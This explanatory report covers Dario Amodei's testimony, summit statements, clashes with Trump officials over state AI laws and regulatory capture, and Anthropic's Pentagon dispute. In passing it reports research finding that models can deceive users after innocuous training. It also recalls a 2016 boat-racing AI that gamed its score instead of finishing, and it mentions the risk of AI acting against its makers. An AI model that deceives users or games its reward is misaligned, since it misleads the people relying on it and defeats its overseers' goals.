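# Dario Amodei's relations with governments, summits and political critics

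## What has Amodei asked of governments at the White House, in the Senate and at summits?

Dario Amodei is the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He and several colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells Claude to individuals, businesses and governments, so Amodei is warning governments about a product he also sells them. He says Anthropic's government work includes a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and an offer of Claude across the federal government for $1. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion and reported that it had filed confidentially to go public.

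Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave three reasons for building a technology he considers dangerous: its benefits could be profound, if America gave it up, it would leave the technology to adversaries, and the best defences against powerful AI often need powerful AI. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's stricter safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. The weakness in this argument is that a strong new competitor also gives everyone else a reason to hurry, and Amodei conceded in the same testimony that "not every actor will behave responsibly".

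### Washington in 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The topics listed in the White House (2023) readout were openness about AI systems, ways to check their safety, and protection against attackers. President Biden dropped by to tell the executives that their products had to be safe before release. The executives promised only to keep talking to the administration.

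Eleven weeks later, the administration had written commitments from seven companies, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names Anthropic alongside Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and some of the commitments called for outsiders to examine commercial systems, according to the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thanked the president for obtaining them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" four days later, when he opened the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

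Amodei testified at that hearing, on 25 July 2023, and did not defend the commitments as sufficient either. He asked for a law requiring new models to pass a battery of safety tests before release, with third parties and government security experts among the testers. In his written testimony, he also called for tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that a developer would find a dangerous ability before building further on it. He asked the government to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models that thieves might copy from a company's servers, and to fund research on testing, which he described as a science in its infancy.

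Amodei told the senators to make policy for the AI of two or three years ahead, because three things were growing: the number of chips used to train a model (two- to fivefold a year), the speed of those chips (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling yearly). Together, his figures imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. He then applied the trend to biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find steps in making such weapons, and had found that the models of the time could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He argued that if the trend continued for two or three more years, there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them.

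That claim is an extrapolation from a study the public could not check. Amodei described the findings only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish the missing steps for making a bioweapon, but withholding the details left his most alarming claim dependent largely on his company's word.

In his written testimony, Amodei said that strict standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be a necessary outcome. He hoped the standards would instead lead companies to compete to be the first able to deploy safely.

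His fellow witnesses went further than Amodei. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, wanted licences for the people and organisations that develop AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted the power to recall systems that break the rules. Amodei proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that does not police companies, oversee the testing, but Blumenthal wanted an agency with real enforcement power.

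Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, focused more on who owned Anthropic than on bioweapons. When he asked about a reported $300 million investment by Google for at least a tenth of the company, Amodei said it sounded "broadly correct", but that Google held no board seats and the relationship was mostly about hardware. Hawley replied that a promise to build ethical models means little when "ethical" depends on who controls the technology. In his opening statement, he had called the control of AI by one, two or three corporations "the true nightmare". His objection is serious because a model can pass every mandatory safety test and still make its owner too powerful.

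Blumenthal had said he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws". Three years later, safety testing for the biggest AI companies was still voluntary under President Trump's new executive order, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) noted.

### Bletchley Park, and a prototype for regulation

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there, including China's, signed a non-binding declaration about the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). In his remarks, Amodei explained the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had written for itself two months earlier.

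Under the policy's "if-then" rules, if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train a more powerful one until specified safeguards are in place. Amodei set out the levels in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 begins when a model could practically help someone planning mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then protect the model well enough that criminals cannot steal it, and the public version must never give out the dangerous information, even when expert testers try to extract it. Amodei admitted that this would take research breakthroughs. At level 4, a model can also act on its own at a near-human level, and Anthropic would probably have to understand its inner workings in detail to argue that it was safe.

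Amodei justified frequent testing by comparing AI to a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Developers can predict that the next AI model will be better in general, but not which particular new skills it will have.

He told the governments present that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute, and that they should turn the best parts of each company's version into testing regimes with real oversight. Until they did, Anthropic's policy bound only the company itself, and only through its board, which answers to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also set the thresholds and ran the tests. Anthropic's *Policy recap Q4 2023* records that in the same months the company backed a code of conduct from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies.

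A year later, in November 2024, the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted an AI safety meeting in San Francisco, shortly after the American and British safety institutes had published their tests of an Anthropic model. According to The Edge Singapore, Amodei still wanted testing to be required, telling the meeting, "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," but adding that governments needed to be careful about how they did it.

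### Paris: the "missed opportunity"

France hosted the next large summit in February 2025. It was called the AI Action Summit and no longer had "safety" in its title. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a few side events dealt with loss of human control over AI, but the leaders preferred to talk about speeding up progress. Amodei attended and then published a statement that thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity".

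In the statement on Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* page, Amodei forecast that AI would amount to a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing in the world, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The comparison presents AI as a matter for foreign ministries as much as for technology regulators, and each of his three complaints follows from it.

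Amodei complained that the summit had neglected which countries would lead in AI. He argued that democracies had to stay ahead so that authoritarian states could not use AI to gain global military dominance, and that this required much more attention to who gets chips and chipmaking equipment. In practice, this argument supports chip export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips to countries such as China.

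His complaint about risk covered both the danger that terrorists might use AI to build weapons and the danger that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes. Nearly 100 experts had published a scientific report on these dangers before the summit, and Anthropic's researchers had found that models can deceive their users even after seemingly innocuous training. By then, more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans like Anthropic's. Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part.

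On the economy, Amodei complained that nobody was preparing for what might be the largest change to the labour market in history. That week Anthropic had released its Economic Index, which tracks the work people use Claude for and whether Claude assists them or does the task in their place. He said governments, which have far greater resources, should do similar tracking and eventually adopt policies to share the gains.

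Two of these complaints are in tension. China attended the summit and signed its declaration. Its presence helps when the topic is an AI that escapes everyone's control, but makes it hard to plan how to stay ahead of China. Amodei asked for both topics to be at the top of the next agenda and did not say how one summit could address them both.

Amodei was also asking governments for less. In 2023 he wanted them to keep models that failed their tests from reaching the public. In Paris he wanted them to enforce openness about safety plans, which a company could satisfy even if its plan was weak. He gave no reason in the statement for the narrower request. It may be partly that testing was immature, and politics may also have played a part, since an administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office in Washington three weeks earlier.

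The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security, a view close to Amodei's own. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit made its reasons fairly clear. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

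Others thought Paris was right to move on from talk of human extinction, because existential risk is hard to legislate about. Amodei himself made this point to the Senate in 2023, when he called long-term risks abstract and distant and suggested approaching them through nearer ones. Time ministers spend on existential risk also leaves less for harms people already suffer, such as biased decisions and fraud. And most countries do not own a frontier model. Their pressing worry is that a few foreign companies do, and a summit about the dangers of frontier models naturally gives those companies a central role, which is Hawley's objection on a global scale.

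The argument is strong on whose problems a summit should address. It is weaker as a reply to Amodei, because two of his three complaints, about misuse and jobs, concerned dangers he expected within a few years and did not depend on a belief in extinction risk.

### New Delhi and Évian

The summits did not return to their earlier focus on safety. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, titled their review of the series "From Safety to Impact", and the Indian government called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. There, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, adopted a closing declaration that Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as nonbinding and thin on operational detail. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised global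 oversight of AI in his speech at the summit.

At the New Delhi summit, Amodei did not complain that the agenda differed from the one he had called for a year earlier. In a speech of about five minutes, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he thanked Prime Minister Narendra Modi, announced an office in Bengaluru and partnerships with Indian companies, and said that AI would surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within "a small number of years". He named three risks: AI acting autonomously, misuse by individuals and governments, and lost jobs. He proposed that India and Anthropic work together on safety testing but did not ask for legislation.

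Amodei signed Anthropic up to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies that joined agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI, and to test their models better in languages that developers have neglected. Both promises are voluntary, and the first required little new work from Anthropic because its Economic Index already did much of it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had urgently raised child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these had reached the official outcome. Amodei had made the same complaint in Paris. India was by then Anthropic's second-largest market, which may partly explain why he was polite in New Delhi, though it would also have been odd to attack the host at its own event. He was blunter in an interview that appeared in June. The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly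 Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* reports that he called the summit "extremely disorganised" and said that all such gatherings are.

On 17 June 2026, Amodei urged leaders at a G7 working lunch in Évian-les-Bains to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed the remark. According to a Financial Times account relayed by National Technology News' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*, he sympathised with countries trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands but wanted democracies to act together. President Emmanuel Macron had seated Amodei beside him, at the same table as President Trump and the heads of about a dozen technology companies. The press was not in the room, so accounts of the lunch depend on people who were.

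The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* gives the fullest version of his proposal, based on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Its members would get structured access to frontier models, trade chips and components among themselves but not with China, and cooperate against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the US could lead it, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

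The timing made this hard to sell. Five days earlier, Washington had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide. The episode showed the other G7 members what it means to depend on American AI, and Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, finds that it strengthened their wish for independence. They agreed at the summit to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, while investing in their own technology. If they fear that Washington will restrict their access, a coalition that rations access through Washington does not obviously help. Amodei would presumably reply that agreed rules are safer for allies than sudden orders, but a government that can issue such orders would have to want the rules.

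In Évian, Amodei repeated some points from his Senate testimony, including the need to guard chips and the risks from biology. Other parts of his message had changed a lot. In 2023 he gave employment one sentence, saying that it did not fit neatly into any of his categories of risk, but in New Delhi the economy was the subject on which he most wanted to work with the Indian government. Autonomous AI had gone from an abstract, distant problem to the first risk he named. His audience had also changed, from a legislature that could regulate American companies to heads of government who might make binding agreements with one another. It included American officials from an administration whose members had accused him of fear-mongering.

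In an essay a week before the G7, Amodei wrote that the "country of geniuses" was likely if AI's growth trends held for another year or two. That points to 2027 or 2028, slightly later than the Paris statement's forecast of possibly 2026 or 2027. He had also grown less patient with governments. In the same essay, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, and returned to asking for binding rules.

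## Why do Trump officials accuse him of fear-mongering and regulatory capture?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to serve itself, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He and Amodei had been on opposite sides of a fight over state AI laws for months, and there was also political resentment.

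### The moratorium and SB 53

In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the White House argued that fifty different sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt". In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he objected that it would have stopped the states from acting and put no federal rule in place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

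The White House and Amodei both say they want a single national standard, so they disagree largely about what states may do until there is one. The White House wanted to stop the states before a standard was in place, while Amodei wanted them free to act until Congress did. He then backed a state law himself.

That law was California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed on 8 September 2025. Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. SB 53 requires transparency but gives the state no power to block a model. As Anthropic (2025) described the bill, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers.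 They can be fined for breaking their own published commitments. Amodei says the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption.

Legislators softened the bill. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers withhold assessments of their internal models from the public, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

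Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He has a point about the law's reach. Amodei himself noted that most of the leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, so a rule there is close to a rule for the American industry, and voters in the other 49 states had no say in it.

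### Chips, China and Gulf money

Amodei also wants tighter chip export controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Anthropic asked the White House for them in March 2025. The company asked again that July in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, an otherwise warm response to Trump's AI strategy. Sacks and his allies warned that state laws could let China win the AI race. In his October statement, Amodei answered that the real danger was filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make itself.

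This put him in conflict with Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the restrictions had not slowed China down. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes a deal that let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a limited version of its processors, in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue.

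Amodei had argued in Paris that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, but in July 2025 he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but that a business could hardly run on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reports his estimate that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and his view that access to it would greatly help Anthropic stay at the frontier. The company had turned down Saudi money in 2024. It now planned to accept purely financial investments that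 would give investors no control over the technology, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

The memo does not flatly contradict Amodei's position on chips, since a passive shareholder gets neither chips nor models. But an investor who supplies billions can refuse to supply more, which gives them influence even without a board seat. His reasoning can also justify very different decisions. He had already used the need to stay in front to justify building dangerous technology, and in the memo he used it to justify taking money from governments he considers dictatorships. He does apply the principle to China, even though Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

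### Harris, a dinner and campaign money

The administration also had personal reasons to distrust Amodei. He publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). In early September 2025 he was absent from Trump's dinner for the heads of technology companies. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* says Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance. Sacks had also accused the company of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

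Amodei answered that he had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with Trump, that other Anthropic executives had gone to White House events on health and education, and that the company hired from both parties.

In February, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group led by strategists from both parties. The group supports export controls and opposes preemption (letting federal law override state laws) unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to elect candidates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates. Both descriptions can be true, because a gift reserved for public education frees other donors' money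 for campaigns. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook overriding state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its biggest donors. The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,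 AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, and most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost.

All this came after Sacks's post, so it cannot have caused the post. But it meant Anthropic was spending against donors who share the White House's view of state laws.

### The October exchange

The post was prompted by *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Part of his evidence was that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of awareness that it was an AI system. He also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had published at OpenAI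 in 2016, in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more by circling and crashing through the same targets repeatedly.

Clark's proposals were mild. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving AI systems. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that there would surely be some crisis, so policy ideas should be ready for it. People who work on policy often say this, but it is also what someone already suspicious of fear-mongering would expect to hear from a company that lobbies for rules.

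Sacks replied the next day. A Bloomberg column then argued that the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles. Sacks denied this and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He wrote that Anthropic had chosen to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the investment firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company, which gave him a reason to favor it, but he also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose AI company Hoffman had not named, endorsed Sacks.

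Amodei published his statement on 21 October without naming Sacks. He strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent remark, which he quoted, that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the task was to maximize the good and minimize the bad. He listed Anthropic's government contracts and its praise for Trump's policies. He rejected the charge that Anthropic was harming startups, saying that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He also cited a study in which the conservative Manhattan Institute found Claude less politically biased than most rival models.

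Quoting Vance was a clever way to appeal to Sacks's superior, but it settled nothing because hardly anyone disagrees with the remark. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* judged that the company had kept all its earlier positions while doing damage control.

On 4 December Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" and stressed that Amodei and Trump both wanted America and its democratic allies to win the AI race. Relations still got much worse in 2026, with the Pentagon dispute and the export controls on Anthropic's own models. Sacks left his post in March and, Reuters reported, became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

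### Does the capture charge hold?

The charge of regulatory capture is true only if the rules Anthropic wants would cost its rivals more than they would cost Anthropic, the company would benefit overall, and it wants the rules because of that benefit.

SB 53 fits the charge of regulatory capture badly. Most startups fall below the revenue threshold, and the companies above it can easily afford the paperwork. Anthropic says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar safety plans. The fines are trivial for companies this large. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion, or $1 million about every eleven minutes. Anthropic does gain modestly at the expense of other large companies, because the law stops them from saving money by dropping practices that Anthropic would keep anyway.

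Sacks's claim is stronger if "state regulatory frenzy" means more than SB 53. The moratorium would have blocked every state's AI laws, including any without exemptions for small companies. By opposing it, Anthropic helped leave startups exposed to whatever laws other states might pass, while Anthropic itself is large enough to afford lawyers in all fifty. Even so, the moratorium was rejected 99 to 1, which makes it hard to call Anthropic "principally responsible."

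The more serious case concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, argued that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, it "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly" (a market with very few sellers). The company's finances make this plausible. A Chinese account of its share prospectus, *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026), reports $518 billion in spending commitments for computing and infrastructure, while many large customers have no long-term contract. The price businesses paid per million tokens (the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for) had dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), by an analyst, notes that open-weight models can set the price without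 winning much of the market. A rule that held them back could therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than SB 53, and so could chip export controls, which slow the Chinese developers who are undercutting it.

Amodei denies wanting protection from competition. In July 2026 a cheap Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the best American models, and Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Google and OpenAI signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he said that banning Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal". He added that a ban would not stop criminals, since they are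 rarely the legitimate American businesses it would affect.

A Chinese opinion column, however, 佘 (2026), in *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸*, relays a New York Times report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. This does not prove Amodei's denial false, because a restriction can stop short of a ban, but if the report is accurate, the denial is much less reassuring. OpenAI's signature on the letter would also count for little.

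In August Amodei answered the capture charge directly, after the investor Gavin Baker blamed his warnings for a public backlash against AI. 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026) reports that Amodei called the choice between regulation and dispersed power a false dilemma. He said AI tends to concentrate power anyway because scale matters so much, and that good rules could restrain the leading companies while leaving room for challengers. He wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and supported a Trump administration plan to test open-weight models in the same way once they neared the frontier. Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

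The same tests would burden developers of open models more than developers of closed ones. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, its maker can still change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an open developer has more to prove before release. This is a sound safety reason for strict testing, but it also suits a company that sells closed models. A sincere safety advocate and a cynical incumbent might ask for the same rule, so the rule alone is not enough to determine Amodei's motive.

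Other evidence mostly suggests that he is sincere. The boat experiment came out more than four years before Anthropic existed, when he had no such company to protect. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports investors' complaints that he ignored experienced advice, even about the Pentagon dispute and the limits on Anthropic's models. He also refused a director's suggestion of a cheerful advertising campaign about AI's benefits. The company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones.

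Amodei's warnings have not helped Anthropic's business in Washington either. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. Critics accused the company of helping to bring about the ban on foreign access to its models. A company seeking to capture its regulator would normally try harder to please it. One could reply that Anthropic was courting California and a future Congress instead, and that frightening claims about a product also advertise its power. But this strategy risked a lot of current business for an uncertain reward.

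The Gulf memo suggests that Amodei could sincerely favour rules that entrench his company. If he believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, he will tend to see what helps Anthropic as helping the world. A rule that profits Anthropic may still be a good one, though. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day he shared an essay calling for federal regulation, but Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, shows only that the two happened together. The worry about who writes the rules is not confined to the right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

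Sacks and his colleagues have interests of their own. As a special government employee, he could work for the White House and in the private sector at the same time, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accuses him of orchestrating giveaways to the AI and crypto industries. It notes that the advisory council he now co-chairs includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen, who gave $25 million to Leading the Future. These ties do not refute what Sacks said about Anthropic, but light regulation also benefits some of the people who advise the president.

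## What was the Pentagon dispute about, and how have the courts ruled?

In the autumn of 2025, while Sacks was accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, the Pentagon was asking the company for wider use of Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using the model since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the history of the dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won the agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

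The work follows from Amodei's argument in Paris that democracies must stay ahead in AI, since somebody has to supply them with it. But in a January 2026 essay he also called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He wanted to arm the American government but also limit what it could do with Claude, especially to its own citizens.

### The two limits

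Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always forbade lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans.

During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the military use the model for anything legal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. In it, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

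Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions autonomously in combat, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, he worried partly that Claude might mistakenly collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection.

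The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides were arguing mostly about who decides. The Pentagon could argue that Congress should fill any gap in the law, and that a supplier who is impatient with Congress still does not have its authority.

### The ultimatum

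Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from military systems on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

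Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. But the threats could be consistent if the military needed the product and also saw danger in the supplier's control over it.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

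At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered the designation and declared that nobody who does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

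Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

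Within hours of the break, OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He told his staff that Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. The government later cited the memo as a reason to distrust him. The memo cannot have prompted the designation, since it became public a day afterwards and Lin found no sign that officials had seen it earlier. Its tone differs sharply from that of Amodei's January email to Michael, which professed "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise.

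### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still in military systems. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described how Maven, an AI targeting system from the contractor Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time.

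One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported in June. The military also said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News.

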